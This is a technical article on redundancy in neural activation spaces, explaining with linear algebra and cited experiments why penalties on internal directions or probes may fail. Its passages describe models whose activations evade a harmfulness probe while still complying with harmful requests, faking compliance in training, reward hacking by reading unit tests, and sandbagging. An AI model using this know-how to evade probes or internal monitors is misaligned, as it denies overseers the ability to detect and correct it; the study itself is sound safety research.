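# Redundancy in neural activation spaces and the limits of constraining a model's internal representations

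## Activations, directions and penalties on them

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, each of which computes a list of numbers from the previous list. Most safety training is based only on the final output. Researchers have also begun to train networks under constraints on the intermediate numbers, for instance by penalising an internal pattern that accompanies harmful answers. Redundancy is a central obstacle to this approach. A network can often produce the same behaviour from many different internal states, so it may satisfy the constraint and still produce the behaviour from a state that the constraint does not cover.

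### Vectors inside a network

An activation is the vector of numbers that a network computes at one layer and one position of the input. In a language model, the positions are tokens, the words or word fragments that make up the text. Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which every layer computes an update and adds it to a running vector called the residual stream. Whatever an early layer adds therefore stays available to later layers unless a layer in between adds its opposite. The vector has a fixed number of entries, d, which ranges from a few hundred in small image models to several thousand in language models.

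An activation h is then a point in a space with d axes. A direction v is a vector of length one in that space. The dot product h·v, found by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results, is the component of h along v. If h = (3, 4) and v = (1, 0), it is 3. The cosine between two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 if they point the same way, −1 if they point opposite ways and 0 if they are orthogonal (at right angles). Moving an activation along one direction leaves its component along every orthogonal direction unchanged. A penalty on h·v therefore leaves the other d − 1 dimensions, almost the whole space, unconstrained.

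Work on directions assumes the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a network represents a concept such as formality or harmfulness along a direction, or in the subspace spanned by a few directions. Researchers usually find the direction in one of three ways.

The simplest way to find a concept's direction is the difference of means, which is the average activation when the concept is present minus the average when it is absent. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed refusal directions this way from only 32 prompts that a model should decline and 32 that it should answer.

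A linear probe is a small classifier that computes a score w·h + b from an activation h. Training chooses the vector w and the number b so that the score separates activations with the concept from those without it. The vector w, scaled to length one, is the concept's direction.

A researcher can train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) without naming a concept in advance. The SAE computes f = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and then rebuilds the activation as ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec. The vector f is much longer than h, but most of its entries are zero for any given input. Each entry is a latent, and the matching column of W_dec is that latent's direction. After training, the researcher has to find the relevant latents among tens of thousands. On *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark for detecting concepts and steering models, even simple baselines outperformed SAEs, so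 SAEs are more appealing for discovering concepts than for controlling models.

These methods can give different directions for the same concept. Suppose the first coordinate of an activation holds the concept plus some noise, and the second holds the same noise alone. The difference of means is (1, 0), since only the first coordinate changes with the concept. The best probe points along (1, −1), because subtracting the second coordinate cancels the noise. The probe detects the concept better, but the difference of means better describes how the concept changes the activation. The choice of direction affected accuracy in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which trained a classifier of bird photographs to ignore the background by penalising its dependence on one background direction. Accuracy on the worst combination of bird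 and background was about 90% with the difference of means and about 80% with a probe's direction.

Researchers can act on a direction v in three ways. Steering adds it to the activation h while the network runs, h ← h + αv, with α setting the strength. Ablation removes the component of h along v, h ← h − (h·v)v, and leaves everything orthogonal to v unchanged. Neither method changes the network's weights, whereas a training penalty changes them so that the network produces different activations.

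### The penalty objective

Training under such a penalty minimises a sum:

L(θ) = L_task(θ) + λ Ω(θ)

Here θ denotes the weights, L_task is the ordinary task loss, Ω is a nonnegative measure of how far the selected features break the rule, and λ is the strength of the penalty. A term like λΩ is called a regulariser. Fel and colleagues start from a stricter problem, minimising the task loss while keeping Ω below a tolerance ε. Minimising the sum L_task + λΩ is a softer version, because at any finite λ the trained model may still break the rule somewhat if that lowers the task loss.

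Published methods differ mainly in Ω. *BLOCK-EM* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026) aims to prevent emergent misalignment, the broad harmful behaviour that can appear after fine-tuning on a narrow harmful task. The method selects SAE latents that control this behaviour and compares each latent's value z with its value z_base in a frozen copy of the original model. The penalty, averaged over tokens, is ReLU(z − z_base)² for latents that rise with misalignment and ReLU(z_base − z)² for latents that fall with it. It is zero until fine-tuning pushes a latent past its original value in the harmful direction.

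*Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) uses a two-sided penalty equal to the squared displacement along one safety direction per layer, averaged over a chosen set of layers. Its description of the method states that the penalty does not directly apply to components orthogonal to these directions.

A probe can also supply Ω. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (Libon et al., 2026) uses a probe whose score s is positive for harmful text, and penalises max(0, 1 + s) at every token of the model's answer. The penalty is zero when every score is at or below −1. Instead of a task loss, the objective has a term that keeps the model close to its original behaviour on benign requests.

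Penalties on activations are motivated by a weakness of training on outputs. Such training rewards responses that look aligned, as Libon and colleagues put it, and a more capable model may learn to produce them without having learned the intended behaviour, for example by faking compliance during training. Fel and colleagues describe the same weakness as underspecification, meaning that many settings of the weights reach the same loss for different reasons. A coding model can earn full reward by solving the problem or by reading the unit tests, so the reward alone cannot distinguish the two. If the activations differ between the two cases, a penalty on them can act on the cause inside the model rather than only on the output.

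That argument assumes that the selected feature causes the behaviour and that no other feature could take its place. The second assumption is more likely to fail. When Libon and colleagues trained a model against a fixed probe, its activations soon crossed to the side that the probe scored as harmless, but the model kept complying with harmful requests.

### Four senses of redundancy

Several different facts about networks go by the name of redundancy, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for another.

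Later layers do not use some components of an activation. To a first approximation, these components form the null space of the readout (the later computation that turns the activation into an output). As Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) point out in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, if adding v makes a model's text more formal, then adding v + v₀ has the same effect for any v₀ in the null space. This redundancy can weaken a penalty. Suppose v and v₀ are orthogonal directions and the penalty applies to the component along v + v₀. Training can then raise the component along v and lower the one along v₀ by the same amount. The penalised quantity does not change, and the output shifts exactly as it would have without the penalty.

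Several directions can each be sufficient to produce a behaviour, which is different from a component being ignored. Joad and colleagues computed eleven refusal directions from eleven kinds of request. The cosines between them were typically 0.4 to 0.6, with some pairs close to orthogonal, but steering along any of them raised refusals of harmful and harmless prompts in nearly the same proportion. The directions are distinct but not independent. At a cosine of 0.5, half the length of one vector lies along the other, and this shared part may cause much of the effect. Steering also adds a vector from outside, so it cannot show that the network ever produces such an activation in ordinary use.

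A probe may recover a concept from one part of the activation after a researcher has removed another part. This shows that the information is still present, not that it affects the model's behaviour. Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, estimated up to ten directions that separate eleven languages, projected them out, and trained new probes on what was left. The new probes still identified the language more than 99.7% of the time. What they read may not be a copy of what was removed. On one set of problems, the ten directions had captured less than half of the variation between translations at some layers, so part of what survived was probably information that the estimate had missed. Not every concept survives removal. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) examines how models encode whether a word takes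 *a* or *an*. In all three models tested, removing a single direction from the word embeddings left new linear and nonlinear probes near chance.

Finally, training can use a network's spare room to build a new encoding. Fel and colleagues held a penalty fixed on the direction that initially encoded the background of the bird photographs. As training went on, the difference of means for the background moved away from that direction, and the network encoded the background where the penalty did not act. Inspecting the original network cannot reveal this re-encoding, because it depends on what the task rewards during later training, how large the training steps are and how long they continue.

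### Three probes

Researchers compare probes that differ in how much they can adapt to find out how training changed a model's representation of a concept. The original probe was trained before the model changed and is reused as is. A refitted probe is a linear probe trained again on the changed model's activations. A nonlinear probe, often a small neural network, can also detect concepts whose encoding is curved or depends on the product of two components.

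If the original probe fails, this shows only that the concept no longer appears in the form that probe detects. When Punglia and colleagues removed the language directions, the original probe's accuracy fell to between 24% and 36% in three of four models, while the refitted probe stayed almost perfect. If a refitted probe succeeds where the original fails, the concept is still linearly readable along a direction the original probe does not use.

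Failure of the refitted probe is more informative because it shows that the layer has no linear trace of the concept that such a probe can find, though a nonlinear code may remain. Suppose a concept c and an unrelated feature s each take the values +1 and −1 with equal probability, and the network stores s in one coordinate and the product cs in another. Neither coordinate correlates with c, so a linear probe does no better than chance, but multiplying the two gives c exactly. Fel and colleagues found something similar when they applied LEACE, a method for removing linearly readable information, at a middle layer of an image model during training. They scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random example with the concept above a random one without it, where 0.5 is chance level. The original probe scored 0.44 and the refitted one 0.59, but a nonlinear probe scored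 above 0.98. Two layers later, linear probes could read the background again.

There is good reason to think that training has erased the concept from the layer only if the nonlinear probe also fails. Even then, the concept may persist at another layer or in a form too complex for the probe to detect.

A probe that still works after training does not prove that the representation stayed where it was. In one of Fel and colleagues' runs on a language model, the difference of means for harmfulness rotated by about 50 degrees during training, yet the original probe's AUROC fell only from 0.87 to 0.84.

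### Encoded and used

All three probes test whether a concept is encoded, meaning that someone can recover it from the activation, not whether the network uses it. With a linear readout, w·h + b, the concept is encoded along v if h·v changes with it, but the output relies on that component only if w·v is not zero. A network can therefore encode a concept strongly along a direction that has no effect on the output.

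Fel and colleagues give the example of a model that screens résumés. It may represent an applicant's gender, provided that changing the gender would not change the score. In other cases, a model needs to represent a concept to be safe. It has to recognise that a request is harmful in order to refuse it, so erasing the concept of harm could make the model less safe.

The usual way to test whether a model uses a direction that a probe has found is to remove the direction and measure how the model's behaviour changes. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) traces this procedure to Elazar and colleagues. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) studies a stage of training at which a small language model prefers the wrong answer more often than chance on a task that involves repeated names. A linear probe could read from the activation whether a name had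 occurred before. That direction was a plausible cause of the error, in which case subtracting it should have helped. But the model did worse as the experimenters subtracted more of it, and subtracting control directions caused no such steady decline. The model did use the direction, but apparently to limit the error.

A model's behaviour can also change while it still encodes the concept. Libon and colleagues found that when they kept updating their probes during training, the model complied with far fewer harmful requests, but a newly trained probe could still detect harmfulness about as well as in the original model. This is useful for monitoring because the concept remains detectable. However, whether a probe detects the concept after training is not evidence of whether the penalty worked.

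## Why different directions can have the same effect: the mathematics

The simplest readout computes a score y = w·h from a d-dimensional activation h, where w is a fixed vector of length one. The strength of the behaviour is proportional to the score. Two activations h and h′ have the same effect exactly when w·(h − h′) = 0, that is, when their difference is orthogonal to w. Such differences make up the readout's null space, which has d − 1 dimensions.

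### A penalty on one direction

Let w = (1, 0), and suppose that a researcher has estimated the behaviour's direction as u = (1, 1)/√2, which is 45 degrees away from w. Before training, inputs that trigger the behaviour produce the activation (1, 0). Its component along u is about 0.71, so a penalty on that component is positive. Training can bring the penalty to zero by moving the activation to h = (1, −1):

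u·h = (1 − 1)/√2 = 0, while w·h = 1.

The behaviour is as strong as before. To see where it went, let u′ = (1, −1)/√2 be the direction orthogonal to u and split the score into two parts:

w·h = (w·u)(u·h) + (w·u′)(u′·h)

At (1, 0) each part contributes one half. At (1, −1) the first part contributes nothing and the second contributes everything.

The same holds approximately in a real network. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove that if a change in an activation is split into orthogonal parts, the effects of the parts sum, to first order, to the effect of the whole change. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole if the rest pushes the other way. In a movie-review task on the small language model Qwen2.5-0.5B, they copied last-layer activations from one input's run into another's. Copying a single trained direction moved the answer about three times as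 far as copying the whole activation, so the remaining dimensions must have pushed it back by about twice the whole effect. A large effect along one direction therefore doesn't show that the other directions have little effect.

The activation (1, −1) avoids the penalty, but its length is √2 instead of 1. If the cosine between w and u is c, the shortest activation with a score of 1 and no component along u is (w − cu)/(1 − c²). Its length is 1/√(1 − c²), which is 2.3 at c = 0.9 and 7.1 at c = 0.99. The length formula also holds for several penalised directions if c is the length of w's projection onto the space they span. Penalising more directions can increase the length required, but it does not rule the behaviour out until c reaches 1.

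Length matters because transformers rescale an activation to a standard size before using it. After rescaling, the score depends on w·h/‖h‖, where ‖h‖ is the length of h, and this ratio cannot exceed √(1 − c²) when u·h = 0. At c = 0.99 the limit is 0.14. This may still be enough to produce the behaviour, because an activation in a large model encodes many things at once and the behaviour may have originally needed a cosine of only 0.1 with w.

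A single penalty is enough if it holds w·h at zero and the readout cannot change. If training can change the readout, it can replace w = (1, 0) with (0, 1) and produce the activation (0, 1). The score is then 1 again, while the component along the old w is zero. In a transformer, the readout consists of every layer after the penalised one, so all of those layers would have to stay fixed. The penalty would also have to cover every token position, since attention lets later layers combine activations from different positions. Tanyel and Ayvaz call all the positions of one layer together a complete cut, because the input can affect the output only through them. If the penalty covers only the last token, the input can still affect the output through earlier tokens.

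Some behaviours depend on several scores, y = Wh, where each row of the matrix W gives one score. If W has r linearly independent rows, its rank is r and its null space has dimension d − r. Holding all the scores fixed requires at least r penalised directions, whose span must contain every row of W. With only q < r directions, the scores can still vary in at least r − q dimensions. Even r directions fail if their span only approximates that of the rows, because h can still move perpendicular to all of them and change the scores, as in the example.

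### A limit on orthogonal alternatives

If penalizing one direction is not enough, a researcher may look for others to add to the penalty. Geometry limits how many orthogonal directions can have the same effect through one score, so this search may not be hopeless.

Let v₁, …, vₙ be mutually orthogonal unit vectors, each with a cosine of at least a with w. By Pythagoras, the squared components of w along them cannot add up to more than the squared length of w:

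(w·v₁)² + … + (w·vₙ)² ≤ 1

Every term on the left is at least a², so na² ≤ 1 and n ≤ 1/a². This limit can be reached by setting w = (v₁ + … + vₙ)/√n, which gives each vᵢ a cosine of 1/√n with w.

A similar argument works for vectors that are only nearly orthogonal. Suppose that their pairwise dot products are at most δ, with δ < a², and let s be the sum of all n vectors. Since w·s is at least na, the squared length of s is at least n²a². Multiplying out the sum shows that the same squared length is at most n + n(n − 1)δ. Combining the two gives

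n ≤ (1 − δ)/(a² − δ).

Vectors weakly aligned with w also have to be long. A vector of length ℓ whose cosine with w is a changes the score by ℓa, so it needs length 1/a to match the effect of a unit vector along w.

| Smallest cosine with w (a) | Most orthogonal vectors | Most vectors with dot products up to 0.005 | Length for equal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.3 | 11 | 11 | 3.3 |
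| 0.1 | 100 | 199 | 10 |
| 0.05 | 400 | no limit from this formula | 20 |

Once δ reaches a², the formula gives no limit, and the number of vectors can grow exponentially with the dimension. One can build such a large set by giving every vector the same component a along w and making the remainders nearly orthogonal to one another. It is hard to determine how many nearly orthogonal vectors fit into a space of a given dimension. *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors* (2025) connects this problem to open problems in sphere packing and gives only estimates.

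The eleven overlapping refusal directions of Joad and colleagues are consistent with this account. If every pair had a cosine of exactly 0.5, each direction would have a cosine of about 0.74 with their average. The more directions there are, the weaker their connection to any one score. One search described in the next section found about 800 orthogonal vectors that make a model write code. The largest cosine they could all have with a single w is 0.035, and each would then need to be 28 times as long as a vector along w to have the same effect.

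For a readout of rank r, the limit rises to r/a², where a is now the length of each unit vector's projection onto the space spanned by the rows of W. These limits all assume a linear readout. If a vector produces the behaviour even though its projection is too small relative to its length, it must act in some other way, for instance by pushing the activation into a region where the network responds differently.

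### The null-space proposition

The part of a language model after a given layer is not linear, but a linear approximation describes how small changes to that layer's activation affect the output. The output is a vector o of logits, one score for each token in the model's vocabulary. The Jacobian J is the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the rate at which logit i changes with entry j of the activation. Venkatesh and Kurapath use J to prove, in four steps, that a model's behaviour is not enough to identify one correct steering vector.

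1. Adding a steering vector v with a small strength α changes the logits by approximately αJv.
2. Suppose that some non-zero vector v₀ satisfies Jv₀ = 0.
3. Then J(v + βv₀) = Jv for every number β, so v + βv₀ changes the logits by the same amount as v.
4. The null space of J has dimension d − rank(J). If the rank is less than d, a suitable v₀ exists, and varying β gives infinitely many vectors with the same first-order effect. They point in different directions unless v is itself a multiple of v₀.

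Venkatesh and Kurapath assume that the network is differentiable almost everywhere, that the prompts vary enough for different values of the trait (such as more or less formal) to produce distinguishable activations, and that the Jacobian J has rank at least one, so steering can have some effect. Step 4 also requires the rank to be less than d, which none of these assumptions implies. Venkatesh and Kurapath argue for this condition separately, on the grounds that the effective rank of J is low in practice.

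The proposition is also weaker than their definition of equivalent steering vectors, which requires identical outputs on every prompt and at every strength α. For a smooth network, the error of the linear approximation grows with α². For a network built from ReLU units, the approximation is exact until a unit switches on or off. A unit whose input is below zero has a derivative of zero, so a direction that feeds only into that unit belongs to the null space at that activation. A large enough step along that direction switches the unit on and changes the output.

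### Whether language models have such a null space

A matrix with more columns than rows must have a nontrivial null space. The Jacobian from the residual stream to the logits has more rows than columns, because the vocabulary has more entries than the activation has dimensions. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, the Jacobian has 256,000 rows and 2,304 columns, so its shape allows all 2,304 dimensions to affect the output. Venkatesh and Kurapath accept in their appendix that the rank can be as high as d, the dimension of the activation.

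Other parts of a transformer do have a guaranteed null space. Each layer contains a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which expands the activation into a longer hidden vector and then maps it back to its original length. In GPT-2 Small, the second step maps 3,072 dimensions to 768, so its null space has at least 2,304 dimensions, three quarters of the total. Changes to the hidden vector within this null space have no effect on the MLP's output, as Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) point out in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*. Anyone who penalizes these hidden activations has to account for an exact null space, which the residual stream may not have.

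Singular values give a finer measure than rank. They are the factors by which a matrix stretches or shrinks a set of orthogonal directions, and a direction with a singular value of zero is exactly null. Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, computed Jacobians for three language models and multiplied them together to follow a small change from the first layer to the last. They summarised the result by an effective rank, the exponential of the entropy of the squared singular values after scaling them to sum to one. In Llama 3.1 8B, the effective rank was 6.7 out of 4,096 for a change at the first layer and about 436 for a change just before the last layer. Training produces much of this concentration. In OLMo 3 7B, the effective rank of the full product fell from about 326 at random initialisation to about 42 at the end of pretraining.

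The effective rank can be low even when every direction has an effect. For example, if one singular value is 100 and the other 4,095 are all 1, the effective rank is only about 20, although no direction shrinks. Fernando and Guitchounts also report that the ratio of the largest to the smallest singular value at each layer of Llama ranges from about a hundred to a million. Since these ratios are finite, each layer's Jacobian is invertible, and so is their exact product. Changes in most directions may have a relatively weak effect on the final activation, but they do not disappear. The calculation kept only 512 singular values at each step. It also treated each token in isolation, so it leaves out effects that pass through attention to other tokens.

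A steering vector is the same for every input, so one of its components can be ignored only if it is null on every input. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) formalise this condition in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. They define the behavioural null space of a function ψ on a set X of activations as the set of all vectors v such that ψ(x + v) = ψ(x) for every x in X. This space can be much smaller than the null space at any single activation. If the Jacobian is (1, 0) for one input and (0, 1) for another, each Jacobian has a one-dimensional null space, but no non-zero vector is in both.

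Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*, define the matrix Σ = E[JᵀJ], where E is the average over inputs. For any vector v, vᵀΣv is the average squared length of Jv, so it is zero only if v has no first-order effect on the output for any typical input. They estimated the effective rank of Σ at one layer of Gemma-2-2B as about 1,990 out of 2,304, which would leave few directions with little or no effect on the output. This is a rough estimate, extrapolated from counts of influential SAE latents. Its 95% interval runs from 545 to 5,130, well past the maximum possible value of 2,304, and another summary of the same data gave about 280.

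A common null space matters less for a training penalty than for steering, because training can shift the activation differently for each input. Each activation only needs to be able to move in some direction that its own Jacobian maps to zero and that affects the penalty. Some logits can also change without affecting the behaviour. If the behaviour depends on a single smooth score, d − 1 dimensions leave that score unchanged to first order, whatever the rank of J. Moving along them may alter other outputs, and the task loss discourages this only where those outputs matter for the task.

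### Variation is not influence

Venkatesh and Kurapath collected activations from 200 prompts, computed their covariance matrix, and counted its singular values above 0.01, which does not measure the rank of the Jacobian. They counted 57 to 63 dimensions for Llama-3.1-8B and 116 to 139 for Qwen2.5-3B. With one activation per prompt, the covariance matrix has rank at most 199, so the count had to be small compared with d. The reported null-space fractions, about 94% for Llama and 86 to 88% for Qwen, also do not follow from these counts. For Llama, a count of 57 out of 4,096 dimensions would give a null-space fraction of 98.6%. The reported fractions match dividing the counts by 1,000 instead of by d.

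A more basic difficulty is that covariance describes how activations vary, whereas the Jacobian describes how the output responds to changes in them. Makelov and colleagues illustrate the difference with a small network. An input x produces the activation h = (x, 0, x), and the output is y = 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The first coordinate varies but has no effect on the output, and they call such a direction disconnected. The second never varies but has the largest effect per unit of change, and they call it dormant. An analysis based on covariance would class the dormant coordinate as null and the disconnected one as important.

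A penalty can cause the network to start using a dormant direction. If the penalty holds h₃ at zero, the network can write x/2 into h₂ instead, and the output is again x. The original activations would not have shown that h₂ could be used this way, because it was always zero.

Makelov and colleagues use the example to explain a misleading result from patching, an experiment that replaces an activation's component along a direction with its value from another input. Let the current input be 1 and the other input be 3. Patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2 changes the activation from (1, 0, 1) to (2, 1, 1), and the output becomes 3, as it would if the input were 3. This happens because the disconnected coordinate differs between the two inputs, so patching along this direction also changes the dormant coordinate, which affects the output. They found a similar case in GPT-2 Small, on a task where the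 model has to name the person receiving something. Patching one direction in an MLP's hidden activations reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%. Patching only the part of that direction in the null space had no effect, and patching only the rest reduced the preference by 13.5%.

Tanyel and Ayvaz note that Wu and colleagues dispute this interpretation, and Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the labels in the three-coordinate network depend on the choice of axes. The arithmetic still matters for penalties because a penalty, like patching, measures the activation along a direction. Two vectors that are interchangeable for steering may therefore not be interchangeable as targets of a penalty.

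Rescaling also makes a matrix's null space differ from the set of directions that don't affect the output. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* examined the final matrix of GPT-2, which turns 768 numbers into 50,257 logits.

The 2024 paper found that the final matrix's singular values drop to almost zero at around the 755th, which leaves about a dozen directions with almost no direct effect on the logits. Some neurons write almost entirely along these directions. They still change the model's confidence because they lengthen the activation, so the rescaling before the final matrix shrinks the activation's other components. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) supports this explanation. In versions of GPT-2 without the rescaling step, removing the same neurons had almost no effect. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) found SAE latents along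 similar directions, and removing them changes the model's uncertainty about the next token, apparently through rescaling.

### From ignored components to surviving behaviour

The output of a fixed linear readout of rank r provably does not depend on d − r dimensions of its input. For the residual stream of a language model, measurements support only the weaker claim that many directions have relatively little effect near a given activation. The steering experiments in the next section do not establish the stronger claim, because the orthogonal vectors that Venkatesh and Kurapath added often shifted the logits about as much as the steering vector did.

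Dimensions that the readout ignores do not provide a second way to cause the behaviour. With w = (1, 0), every direction that raises the score must increase the first coordinate, so a penalty on that coordinate blocks them all. Separate routes require a different kind of readout, such as y = max(h₁, h₂), where either coordinate is enough. At the activation (2, 1), the derivative of this readout with respect to h₂ is zero, so the h₂ direction lies in the null space of the Jacobian. Only a larger change, such as setting h₁ to zero, shows that h₂ can sustain part of the output.

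The null space of a readout also does not determine what information a probe could find in it. Suppose the readout is w = (1, 0), so its null space is the second coordinate. An earlier layer might write a concept c into the first coordinate alone, giving (c, 0), or into both, giving (c, c). The null space is the same in both cases, but if we remove the first coordinate, a probe for c would perform at chance in the first case and perfectly in the second.

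Whether training re-encodes the behaviour also depends on the earlier layers. If they can produce only activations of the form (s, 0), holding u·h at zero forces s to zero, and the penalty removes the behaviour even though u is 45 degrees from w. If they can also change the second coordinate, they can produce the activation (1, −1). Gradient descent may still not reach it, depending on the gradients that the constraint leaves in place and on what the task already uses the second coordinate for.

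## Searches for several directions that produce one behaviour

The most direct way to look for alternative directions is to take a steering vector that produces some behaviour and, without changing the model's weights, search at right angles to it for others that produce it too. In the summer of 2024 a researcher tried this on Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, a small model whose residual stream has 2,048 dimensions. The starting vector came from an unsupervised method that optimises a vector of fixed length, added at layer 8, to change the activations at layer 16 as much as possible. It made the model answer many kinds of prompts with Python code.

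The researcher then optimised a second vector at layer 8 so that the activations at layer 16, averaged over the tokens of one prompt, matched those produced by the starting vector as closely as possible. After each step, the program removed any component of the new vector along the starting vector or any vector already found. Repeating the search gave 1,558 orthogonal vectors before it began to return vectors of length zero. More than 800 made the model write code, mostly Python and sometimes JavaScript. The first 700 or so gave almost the same next-token probabilities as the starting vector. Later vectors worked less reliably, and most of those after roughly the thousandth produced no code.

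The new vectors were much longer than the first, about 20 compared with 7. When the researcher shortened some of them to 7, they had no visible effect, and the model refused the harmful test prompt as it does without steering.

The optimisation targeted a state at layer 16 rather than code itself, which partly explains why the resulting behaviour was similar. Hundreds of different changes at layer 8 led to much the same change at layer 16. A penalty on one direction at layer 8 would therefore miss the others, but a penalty at layer 16 should catch more of them because the changes have converged by then.

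### Copies, one shared direction or unnatural inputs

One explanation is that the model stores many copies of a common concept and could use whichever one interferes least with everything else the activation encodes. If so, common concepts should have more copies than rare ones. The next-token probabilities seemed to confirm this at first, since far more vectors matched the starting vector for code than for two rarer behaviours, posing as an alien species and setting a science problem. But when the researcher read the outputs, the count was about 800 working vectors for the rare behaviours as well. This removes the main evidence for copies, though it doesn't rule them out.

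Another explanation is that the code vectors all work through a single direction w. By the limit derived in the previous section, 800 orthogonal vectors can share a cosine of at most 0.035 with w. At length 20, each then has a component of about 0.7 along w. The starting vector has length 7, so it needs a cosine of 0.10 with w to have the same component. One direction can therefore explain all 800 vectors only if the starting vector's cosine with it is about 0.10 or less (an angle of at least 84 degrees). This is possible, because the method that produced the starting vector maximised change without selecting for code, and a random vector in 2,048 dimensions typically has a cosine of only about 0.02 with w.

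The average of the first 20 vectors produced an ordinary refusal, and the average of the first three produced prose, which the researcher took as a sign that the vectors do not combine. A reader then pointed out that averaging n orthogonal vectors of equal length gives a vector shorter by a factor of √n. The average of 20 has a length of 4.5, and even single vectors fail at a length of 7. After rescaling, the averages produced code, although rescaling worked less well for the other behaviours.

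The correction shows that the vectors combine, but it does not resolve the problem with the single-direction explanation. If every vector has a component of 0.7 along w, their average does too, and it should have worked without rescaling.

| Vector added at layer 8 | Length | Component along w, if one direction explains everything | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of the 800 | 20 | 0.7 | code |
| The same vector, shortened | 7 | 0.25 | refusal |
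| Average of 20 | 4.5 | 0.7 | refusal |
| Average of n, rescaled | 20 | 0.7 × √n | code |

The result depends on the vector's length, not on its component along w. The vectors also do not act independently. A rescaled average of 20 contains each of them at a length of only 4.5, which is too short to produce code alone, but together they do produce it. A readout that adds up the squared components along all 800 directions would fit every row of the table. It would respond equally to a vector and its negative, which would be easy to check. The transformer's rescaling may also contribute, since adding a long vector shrinks everything else in the activation. Another informative experiment would start the search from a difference of means for code. If there is one underlying direction and the starting vector is close to it, few vectors orthogonal to the starting vector should be effective.

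The remaining explanation is that long vectors push the model into states it never reaches by itself. Their length is weak evidence for this, because the optimisation did not penalise length and might have found shorter vectors if it had. The vectors work on prompts other than the one used to find them, which is some evidence against this explanation, but artificial perturbations can generalise too.

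Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove that a steered activation almost surely differs from every activation that a prompt can produce. This holds because prompts form a countable set, while steering can move an activation to any point in a continuous space. Their theorem also covers ordinary difference-of-means vectors, so it gives no reason to trust a vector of length 7 more than one of length 20. It rules out only exact equality, so a steered activation could still lie extremely close to one that a prompt produces.

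A comparison with natural activations is more useful. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) examines tasks such as naming the day four days after Monday, for which the activations lie along a curve. Steering along the curve moved the model's answers smoothly from one day to the next. Steering in a straight line took the activations off the curve, and probability jumped between non-adjacent days or went to unrelated words. The corresponding test for the code vectors would be to record activations while the model writes code without steering and look for the 800 directions in them. The researcher suggested this test but did not run it, so it is still unknown whether the directions are copies or unnatural inputs.

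### Adding a random component

Venkatesh and Kurapath tested their null-space proposition on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B with five traits: formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. For each trait, they computed a steering vector v as a difference of means over 50 prompt pairs and added it at the model's middle layer. They then drew a random unit vector u orthogonal to v and steered with v + u instead. Classifiers scored the trait in the model's answers to 100 new prompts.

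They compared the two sets of scores using Cohen's d, the difference between the means divided by the standard deviation, and treated values below 0.2 as negligible. With ten random vectors per trait, d averaged 0.12 for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen. Two independent samples of 100 scores from the same distribution would differ by about 0.11 on average, so the random vectors had almost no detectable effect.

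Some other comparisons gave larger differences. With 50 random vectors per trait, the averages for sentiment in both models and for politeness in Llama were between 0.24 and 0.29. In a test across different kinds of prompts, d reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute this to noisier classifier scores for these traits, but d is divided by the standard deviation, so extra noise should, if anything, make it smaller.

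The small differences are informative only if v itself changes the text. If v had no effect on the trait, v + u would look equivalent to it as well. Venkatesh and Kurapath state that v does have an effect, but they give no effect size, and nearly all their comparisons are between two steered models. Among the tests that score the generated text, only a sweep over steering strengths includes the unsteered model. Another problem is that u has length one, while they neither normalised v nor reported its length. If v had length 10, its cosine with v + u would be 0.995, and the experiment would have compared two nearly identical vectors.

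A comparison between two extraction methods raises the same doubt. The second method used the first principal component, the direction along which the activations vary most. Its cosine with v ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet d never exceeded about 0.25. Venkatesh and Kurapath take the −0.54 case (sentiment in Llama) as evidence that two nearly opposite vectors can have equivalent effects. A simpler reading is that neither vector changed the trait much. A principal component has no natural sign, so unless something fixed the sign, about half of these vectors should have pushed the trait the wrong way if they had any effect.

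When Venkatesh and Kurapath made u as long as v and measured the logits directly, most of the equivalence disappeared. In Qwen, adding u moved the logits 85% to 105% as far as v had moved them, and in Llama 54% to 84%. Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise that the logits under v were closer to those under v + u than to those under an unrelated random vector of the same length, with a ratio between the two distances of 0.47 to 0.73. But a model that responded equally to every direction would give a ratio of 0.71, because v and v + u are one length of v apart, while v and an unrelated vector are about √2 lengths apart. All five of Qwen's ratios lie between 0.67 and 0.73.

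Even a clean result would not have shown another way to cause the trait. The vector v + u still contains all of v, so a penalty on the component along v would still apply to it. The vector u would be an alternative only if it produced the trait by itself.

### Vectors from different methods

Other studies compared steered models with unsteered ones and found effective vectors that have little in common. In *Activation Flow*, Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026) studied language models that sandbag, meaning they deliberately underperform on a test. A prompt or fine-tuning made the models answer science questions wrongly, lowering their average accuracy to 0.05. They used 40 questions with known answers to compute one vector that moves the logits towards the correct answers when added at a single layer. Steering along its direction raised accuracy on new questions to 0.85, compared with 0.92 for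 the honest models.

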